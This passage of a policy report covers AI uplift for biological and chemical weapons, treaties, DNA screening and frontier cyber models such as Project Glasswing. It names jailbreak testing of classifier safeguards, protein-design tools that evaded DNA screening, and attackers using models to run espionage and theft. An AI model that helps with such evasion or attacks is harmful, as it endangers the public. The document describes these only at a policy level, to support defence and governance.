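One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot easily teach. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. But the models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a project by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, looking at a planning step that needed no manual skill. The original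 analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could work. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the manual part was up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

Those 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. A new laboratory trial would be more informative than another benchmark, even a practical one. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, for example, tests how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks.

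Trials with novices also leave out the people who may be closest to building a weapon. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 PhD biologists. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those without one, although even the best plans were not fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that experts can use AI agents to test and revise far more designs than before.

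| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates; 50 students | GPT-4 | Written plans | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from three companies | Laboratory work | Completion rate down 1.4 points; not significant |
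| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate; significant |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Several, including Claude Mythos Preview | Written protocols | 0.64 against 0.37 out of 1; significant |

All four trials concern biology, and the public evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company took a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and set it to seek them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of these molecules, so the exercise did not test whether a model helps with production, which is harder.

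### Acting before the evidence is clear

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without waiting for a large trial. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was the company's own trials, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants, too few for a precise estimate.

Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift in results published nine months later. The safeguards may have been early, but that was a less harmful mistake than being late. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked few ordinary requests, and later models appear to give better laboratory advice.

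It is less clear how much a measured uplift should worry governments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They probably expected the likelihood to increase less than fivefold because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to spread the agent. They were judging an event with very few precedents, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

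Some people may already be trying to use AI to build biological weapons. In September 2026 The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who wanted only trusted researchers to have access to the most capable biological tools. He said Russia, China and North Korea were still developing banned weapons and that their researchers should not get such models. The US government's assessments have been firmer about Russia and North Korea than about China. The requests Anthropic blocked do not show that anyone would have succeeded with the model's help.

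### What the treaties prohibit, and who checks

International law has prohibited chemical and biological weapons for decades, and its definitions are broad enough to cover weapons that AI helps to design. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including chemicals first made after the treaty was written.

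UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw efforts by terrorists and other non-state groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also control related materials. The resolution binds even countries that have not joined the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who checks |
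|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 member states | Never develop, produce or acquire biological weapons | No inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 member states | Never develop, produce, acquire or use chemical weapons; destroy existing ones | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Outlaw and prevent weapons work by non-state groups | A committee reviews states' reports but does not inspect |
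| Seoul ministerial statement | Nobody; political declaration | Develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks | Nobody |

The lack of inspections under the biological treaty has had serious consequences. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. The objection had some merit, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a state can clean it before inspectors arrive.

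Members can consult one another and exchange declarations, but many do not submit any. They can also complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon, but not to search for a hidden programme.

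Chemical inspectors have achieved much more. They verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The United States destroyed the last one in July 2023. Inspection did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty, but inspectors found that it had done so, and members suspended some of its treaty rights in 2021.

### The Seoul promise on thresholds

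In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU identified a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons as a possible severe risk. They said that action on it should be consistent with the two conventions and Resolution 1540. They also aimed to prepare proposals for shared capability thresholds before the next summit, in France.

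That summit took place in February 2025. Its leaders' statement contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The Seoul promise was more specific than most, since it set out which governments would act, what they would produce and roughly when, but the governments missed the deadline.

The uplift trials reveal a practical difficulty with the idea. Suppose governments agreed that a model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' success in a laboratory by five percentage points, from 6.6% to 11.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about

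(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.116 × 0.884 + 0.066 × 0.934) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 515 people

in each group. That makes more than 1,000 people in all, almost seven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. By the time such a trial had finished, the developer might have released a better model.

Governments could instead base the threshold on cheaper tests, such as computer-based problems, and run an occasional laboratory trial to learn how well those tests predict practical success. The threshold would be less precise, but testers could apply it before a model's release.

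### Trump's promise of AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the biological weapons treaty and would develop an AI system to verify compliance (Fluegel, 2025, Carnegie Endowment). The offer was notable because the United States had rejected the inspection plan in 2001.

Trump set no deadline and did not say who would build the system or what it would examine. More than 14 months later, no such system is in use. He stated a purpose but committed to no specific action, so outsiders cannot say exactly when the promise is broken.

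AI could help analysts search satellite images, scientific papers and trade records for signs of a hidden weapons programme. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories and factories could host such a programme and five secretly do. A system that detects four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent sites would produce about 200 false alarms, so only about one flagged site in 50 would be a real violator. Somebody would then have to visit the flagged sites to identify the violators. The biological treaty's main weakness is that it has no inspectors to send, and a better detector would not change that.

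Other states would also have to trust the system. Russia and China are unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model that relies on secret intelligence. The United States could start with public data, publish its method and let several governments test it on sites whose purpose they already know.

That would require international cooperation, which the administration has been wary of elsewhere. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

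### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets useful advice from a model may still need to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This guardrail works whichever model the customer used, even an open-weight one with its refusals removed, because the checks apply to the purchase.

Many of the largest companies already screen orders voluntarily. But screening adds cost and delay, and a customer who wants to avoid it can look for a company that does not screen. Governments have therefore promised rules or guidance, with mixed results.

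| Government | Promise | Date set | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Make federally funded buyers use only companies that screen | 26 April 2025 | Began on time; President Trump ordered a rewrite nine days later |
| United States | Revise or replace those rules | 3 August 2025 | Missed |
| United Kingdom | Issue guidance for companies and their customers | No binding deadline | Published in October 2024; voluntary |
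| European Union | Propose a Biotech Act | End of 2025 | Met; the Commission proposed it in December 2025, with screening duties |

The Biden administration had written the first American rules on DNA screening and tied them to research grants. In an order of 5 May 2025, Trump gave officials 90 days to rewrite the rules so that screening would be more comprehensive and easier to verify. The aim was reasonable, but the administration ordered the rewrite before a replacement was ready, which left laboratories unsure which rules to follow. Its AI Action Plan that July repeated the goal of making federally funded institutions buy from companies that screen.

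Conditions on research grants do not apply to buyers who use private money. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the companies that make DNA to screen orders. Unless Congress passes such a law, a private buyer in the United States can legally order from a company that does no screening. The European proposal would also require screening, but it is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

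Regulators also need to test whether the screening works. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that they had sent disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus to 38 companies, and 36 had supplied them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, and the researchers' legitimate laboratory might have reassured some of the companies. Even so, the result suggests that a company's claim to screen orders is weak evidence that it complies. A regulator could send similar test orders every year and publish the failure rate.

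AI can also weaken DNA screening. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that protein-design tools could alter known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the altered versions most likely to function. This is one of the few cases in which researchers found a weakness, helped to fix it and measured the improvement. But the fix works only at companies that install it, and none of these measures stops someone who can make DNA on their own machine.

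### Amodei's narrow ban

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that all governments could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). He also proposed ways for states to assess models and verify commitments, along with common testing standards and a system for notifying others of serious incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

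The ban by itself would add little for most states. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention already violates it by using AI to develop a biological weapon, and Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw such work by non-state groups. A carefully worded ban could still close some gaps.

The convention prohibits development but does not explicitly prohibit research, and it is unclear whether designing a weapon on a computer without ever making it counts as development or research. The ban could make it illegal to use a model for this purpose even if nobody enters a laboratory. It could also reach countries outside the convention, such as Israel, which has not signed it, and Egypt, which has not ratified it. The Security Council would have to make the ban binding on those countries, as it did with the requirements in Resolution 1540.

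The most useful addition to the ban would be duties on AI developers, whom neither the convention nor the resolution mentions. Without such duties, the ban would mostly restate existing law. States could require developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities, maintain safeguards and report serious attempts at misuse. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing for risks including biological weapons, and for the government to be able to block models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

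How well anyone could check compliance depends on who might break the ban.

| Possible violator | What could reveal a violation | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | Classifiers, account records, DNA orders | Requests disguised as ordinary research |
| Developer that neglects safeguards | Independent tests and audits | Changes made after the test |
| User of an open-weight model | DNA orders, police investigations | Anything done only on a private computer |
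| State weapons programme | Intelligence, defectors | Most work inside a military laboratory |

The ban would be easiest to check on hosted services and hardest in a state programme, which is also where the existing treaty is weakest. For open-weight models, developers could remove dangerous biology from the training data before release, and outside testers could check the result.

Legitimate scientists have reason to worry that a badly written ban could cover vaccine research. Drafters could reduce this problem by following the convention and prohibiting hostile purposes rather than subjects of research, although providers would often have to guess a customer's purpose.

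The proposal is modest enough that states might accept it. It would not need a new institution, because the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 could collect reports on how states had applied it. That might partly answer Kratsios's objection. The United States could still veto a binding resolution, as could China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. Borenstein and Peltz report that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for AI safety.

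Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must hold a review conference by the end of 2027. Before then, each government could name the body that tests models for biological dangers and publish the number of serious misuse attempts that developers had reported to it. Neither step would require inspectors, and outsiders could easily see which governments had taken them.

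## Cyberattacks: restricted release, state norms and continued attacks

Unlike people who guard against biological weapons, software defenders can often fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. A model that finds flaws helps them do this, but it helps attackers just as much, so who gains depends largely on how fast each side acts.

### The race to repair

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a program's security, and then develop an exploit, a way to take advantage of it. Defenders need to find the same flaws, and a working exploit helps them too, because it proves that a suspected flaw is real. The supplier then writes a patch, and its customers install it.

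Suppose a supplier finds a flaw in hospital software and releases a patch, which a hospital installs 30 days later. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to work out what changed. If they need 40 days to turn that into an exploit, the hospital has installed the patch ten days before the exploit is ready. If an AI model cuts the work to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. Installing the patch sooner would shorten that exposure, but finding the flaw sooner would not, because the attackers start work when the patch is released.

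Researchers usually wait before publishing details of a flaw so that users have time to update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the conventional wait as 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. Those periods date from when exploits took longer to write.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple,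 Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Starting with large suppliers makes sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of people who never use the model. Such a repair does less for a water company that runs its own specialised software. In an executive order of 2 June, published by the White House, President Trump directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

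After about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and published figures for each stage of the repairs.

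| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People who examined the flaws found that more than a third were not real or were less serious than the model had estimated. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches, but it also acknowledged a bottleneck in patching. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports.

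Companies fixed their own code faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The open-source projects therefore seem to need paid maintainers at least as much as they need a better model. The June order also called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and prioritize patches. This could reduce the number of duplicate reports that volunteers receive.

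### How large the gain was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

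Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, published high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

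A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code, then count the confirmed flaws each found. Without such a test, Anthropic's totals are good evidence that the programme found many flaws but weak evidence that it needed a restricted model to find them. The case for restricting access is stronger for exploit writing, because that skill showed the clearest improvement and attackers depend on it, while defenders need it only some of the time.

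### From restricted to general release

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that this model, Fable 5, is the same underlying system as Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. They also catch attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and went only to vetted defenders.

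The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders seeking a reward found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

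On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models, but it released Fable 5 only 18 days later. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so it may have finished the work, but outsiders had little time to check. The 63 days were also shorter than the usual 90-day disclosure period, so some of the flaws defenders had found were probably still unfixed.

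Attackers were more likely to exploit those flaws with models that lacked Fable 5's safeguards. GPT-5.5 went on general release about two weeks after Mythos Preview appeared. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began. In AISI's comparison of 8 December 2026, it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks. By that comparison, restricted release gave defenders a head start of seven months at most, which is enough time to repair and update a browser but often not enough to replace a power station's control system.

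### OpenAI's plan for defenders

OpenAI put more emphasis on wide access. In late April it published an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the plan as a vision for "democratizing AI-powered defense". According to CyberScoop, the company offers three levels of access. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5. Security professionals in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme can use it for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. The most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialised work under tighter controls.

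Anthropic first gave access to a short list of organisations and then widened the list, while OpenAI began with a public model and added further levels of access above it. By June the two systems looked similar, with each company offering a safeguarded model to everyone and fewer restrictions to people it had checked. OpenAI's approach reaches more small defenders but depends more on identity checks.

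OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to the company's *Daybreak*. The credits pay for finding more flaws, but the main constraint is now fixing them. A smaller initiative, Patch the Planet, addresses this more directly by helping open-source projects fix the flaws found. More than 30 projects had joined, including curl and Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. The number of patches users have installed would measure either company's programme better than the number of flaws found or dollars offered.

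### What the American order of June 2026 required

In its order of 12 June, a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, the American government required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). News reports often described this licensing requirement as a ban on foreigners using the models. It applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It exempted foreigners who were lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

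The order affected more people than its text covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the order was meant to keep it from foreign spies. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

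Lutnick said the reason was the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Both accounts can be right, since the letter described a danger without evidence that it had grown since the launch three days earlier.

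The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote use, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because export rules do not treat a finished program as a release of its source code, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the code from the program. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

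Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models four days later. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company does not. These promises have a stronger enforcer than most company pledges, but they are so general that he would have wide discretion to judge whether Anthropic had kept them.

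After the dispute, Anthropic sensibly proposed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that companies and governments grade jailbreaks by four criteria: how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the technique that alarmed the government would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. An independent tester, not the developer, would have to do the grading.

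### The UN norms

In 2015, long before these models existed, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly called on all members to follow them, and in 2021 every member reaffirmed them by consensus. The norms do not mention AI, but they apply whatever tools an attacker uses.

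| A state should | To show a breach, an accuser would need evidence of |
|---|---|
| Not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace | Where the attack came from, what the state knew, and its failure to take reasonable steps |
| Not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure | The state's responsibility, its intention and the damage |
| Respond to appropriate requests for help when critical infrastructure is attacked | The request and the reply, or the lack of one |
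| Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | The state's own rules and practice |

Under the norm on territory, a government is not expected to monitor every computer in its country, so it can say that it did not know about an attack. Read strictly, the norm covers only acts that break international law, and lawyers can dispute whether a criminal gang's attack does. The norms also do not clearly prohibit spying, which all the major powers engage in.

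Governments also have mixed motives about reporting flaws. Since 2021 China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days, and critics fear that its spies see the reports before a patch exists. American agencies can keep some flaws secret for their own operations. If models make flaws easy to find, a rival will probably find the same ones, which makes a secret stockpile less valuable and should strengthen the case for repairing the flaws.

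UN members agreed in July 2025 to continue their discussions in a permanent forum. The forum can clarify the norms, but it cannot investigate an attack or rule that a state has broken one. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about AI and cybersecurity. In the passage that Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* quotes, the alliance tells company boards to prepare but does not commit its governments to anything.

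### Joint work against ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. The United States launched the International Counter Ransomware Initiative with about 30 other countries in 2021, and it had 68 members by October 2024. Members share information and train one another's investigators. In 2023 they agreed that bodies under their national governments should not pay ransoms. This promise is specific enough that compliance could be checked if governments disclosed their payments. Neither Russia, where many of the gangs operate, nor China is a member.

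Known ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The promise can explain little of this 35% drop, because most victims who pay are private. A likelier cause is that police from several member countries broke up much of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, in February 2024. Every G7 member received full marks on its 2024 promise to fight cyberattacks, but those marks don't measure such losses.

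Russia has shown that a government can act on the norm about territory when it wants to. In January 2022 its security service raided members of the gang REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. A Russian court later convicted several of the men but released four in June 2025 because of time already served.

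### Documented attacks that used AI

Most public evidence about AI-enabled attacks comes from the companies whose models or networks the attackers used. These five cases date from 2025 and early 2026.

| Operation | Attributed to | Basis for the attribution | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that took instructions from a language model, sent to Ukrainian officials in 2025 | A Russian military intelligence group, with moderate confidence | Ukraine's cyber response agency compared it with the group's earlier activity | A public warning with technical details |
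| Theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, 2025 | An unnamed criminal | Anthropic's account records | Account bans; details shared with partners |
| Spying on about 30 organisations, September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | Anthropic's investigation, mostly unpublished | Account bans; warnings to victims; a hearing in Congress |
| Theft of Mexican government data, December 2025 to January 2026 | Nobody | Conversation logs found by Gambit Security, a private firm | Account bans; some Mexican bodies denied a breach |
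| Break-ins to more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, January to February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals with no known state link | Amazon found the attackers' tools and notes on an exposed server | Details shared with partners |

Models did very different amounts of work in these cases. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80% to 90% of the work in the spying campaign, while people made a few important decisions. The model also invented some results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its output. In the Ukrainian case, the malware used a Chinese open-weight model to write simple commands that a programmer could have supplied in advance.

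In the break-ins Amazon reported, the attackers looked for devices with weak passwords and no second login check, and moved on when a target was better protected. They did not need newly discovered flaws. Ordinary commercial AI tools let a small group with modest skills work on a scale that would once have taken a larger team. Because the attackers used these tools, restricting the most advanced models would not have prevented any of the break-ins, though a second login check would have stopped many of them.

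All five attacks took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They show that people were already using weaker models for serious crime and spying, but they aren't evidence of whether Project Glasswing prevented any attacks. Researchers could estimate its effect by comparing attacks on software that the partners had repaired with attacks on similar software the partners had not yet scanned. They would have to allow for attackers switching from the repaired software to the unscanned software.

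China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved in the September 2025 campaign, and Russia routinely denies accusations of hacking. Such denials are weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would issue them too. But some independent security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing few technical details that others could check, and believing an accusation based on a company's private records requires a good deal of trust.

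### Why attribution limits a finding

Investigators have to trace an attack from a computer to a person, from the person to an organisation, and from the organisation to a government's decision. Suppose they are 95% sure that the attackers worked from a certain country. If so, they are 80% sure that the attackers worked for its government, and if that is also right, 90% sure that the government ordered this operation. The probability that all three conclusions are right is

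0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 68%.

Each step looks convincing, yet there is almost a one-in-three chance that the government did not order the attack. The evidence may justify warning potential victims, but it is weak support for sanctions. The norm on territory avoids the second and third steps but requires proof of what the government knew.

AI can remove some of the clues that investigators use to link an attack to a known group, such as awkward English, a favourite way of writing code or a repeated mistake. It can also imitate another group's habits. If the attacker uses a hosted model, however, the provider may have a record of every instruction the attacker gave. These records are much better evidence of what the model did than of who was paying the attacker. There may be no records if the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

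Even if it were certain who was responsible for an attack, that would not always establish a breach of the norms. If Anthropic was right about the September 2025 campaign, China spied on companies and government agencies, which the norms do not clearly forbid. Deliberately damaging a power grid would be a much clearer violation, but none of the five cases involved such damage.

Developers could make their accusations more credible by letting an AI security institute examine the evidence in confidence. The institute could then publish how sure it was about each step, without revealing customers' data or investigators' methods. An institute in a third country would be more persuasive than one whose government is a rival of the accused state.

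The norm on requests for help is easier to test because no one has to prove who ordered an attack. If servers in China were used to attack a hospital in Ohio, American officials could send the servers' addresses through the planned US–China incident channel and ask China to shut them down. They could later publish the date of the request and what China did. If China did nothing, it could no longer claim that it had not known about the attack. The United States would have the same duty to respond if China reported an attack from servers in Virginia.
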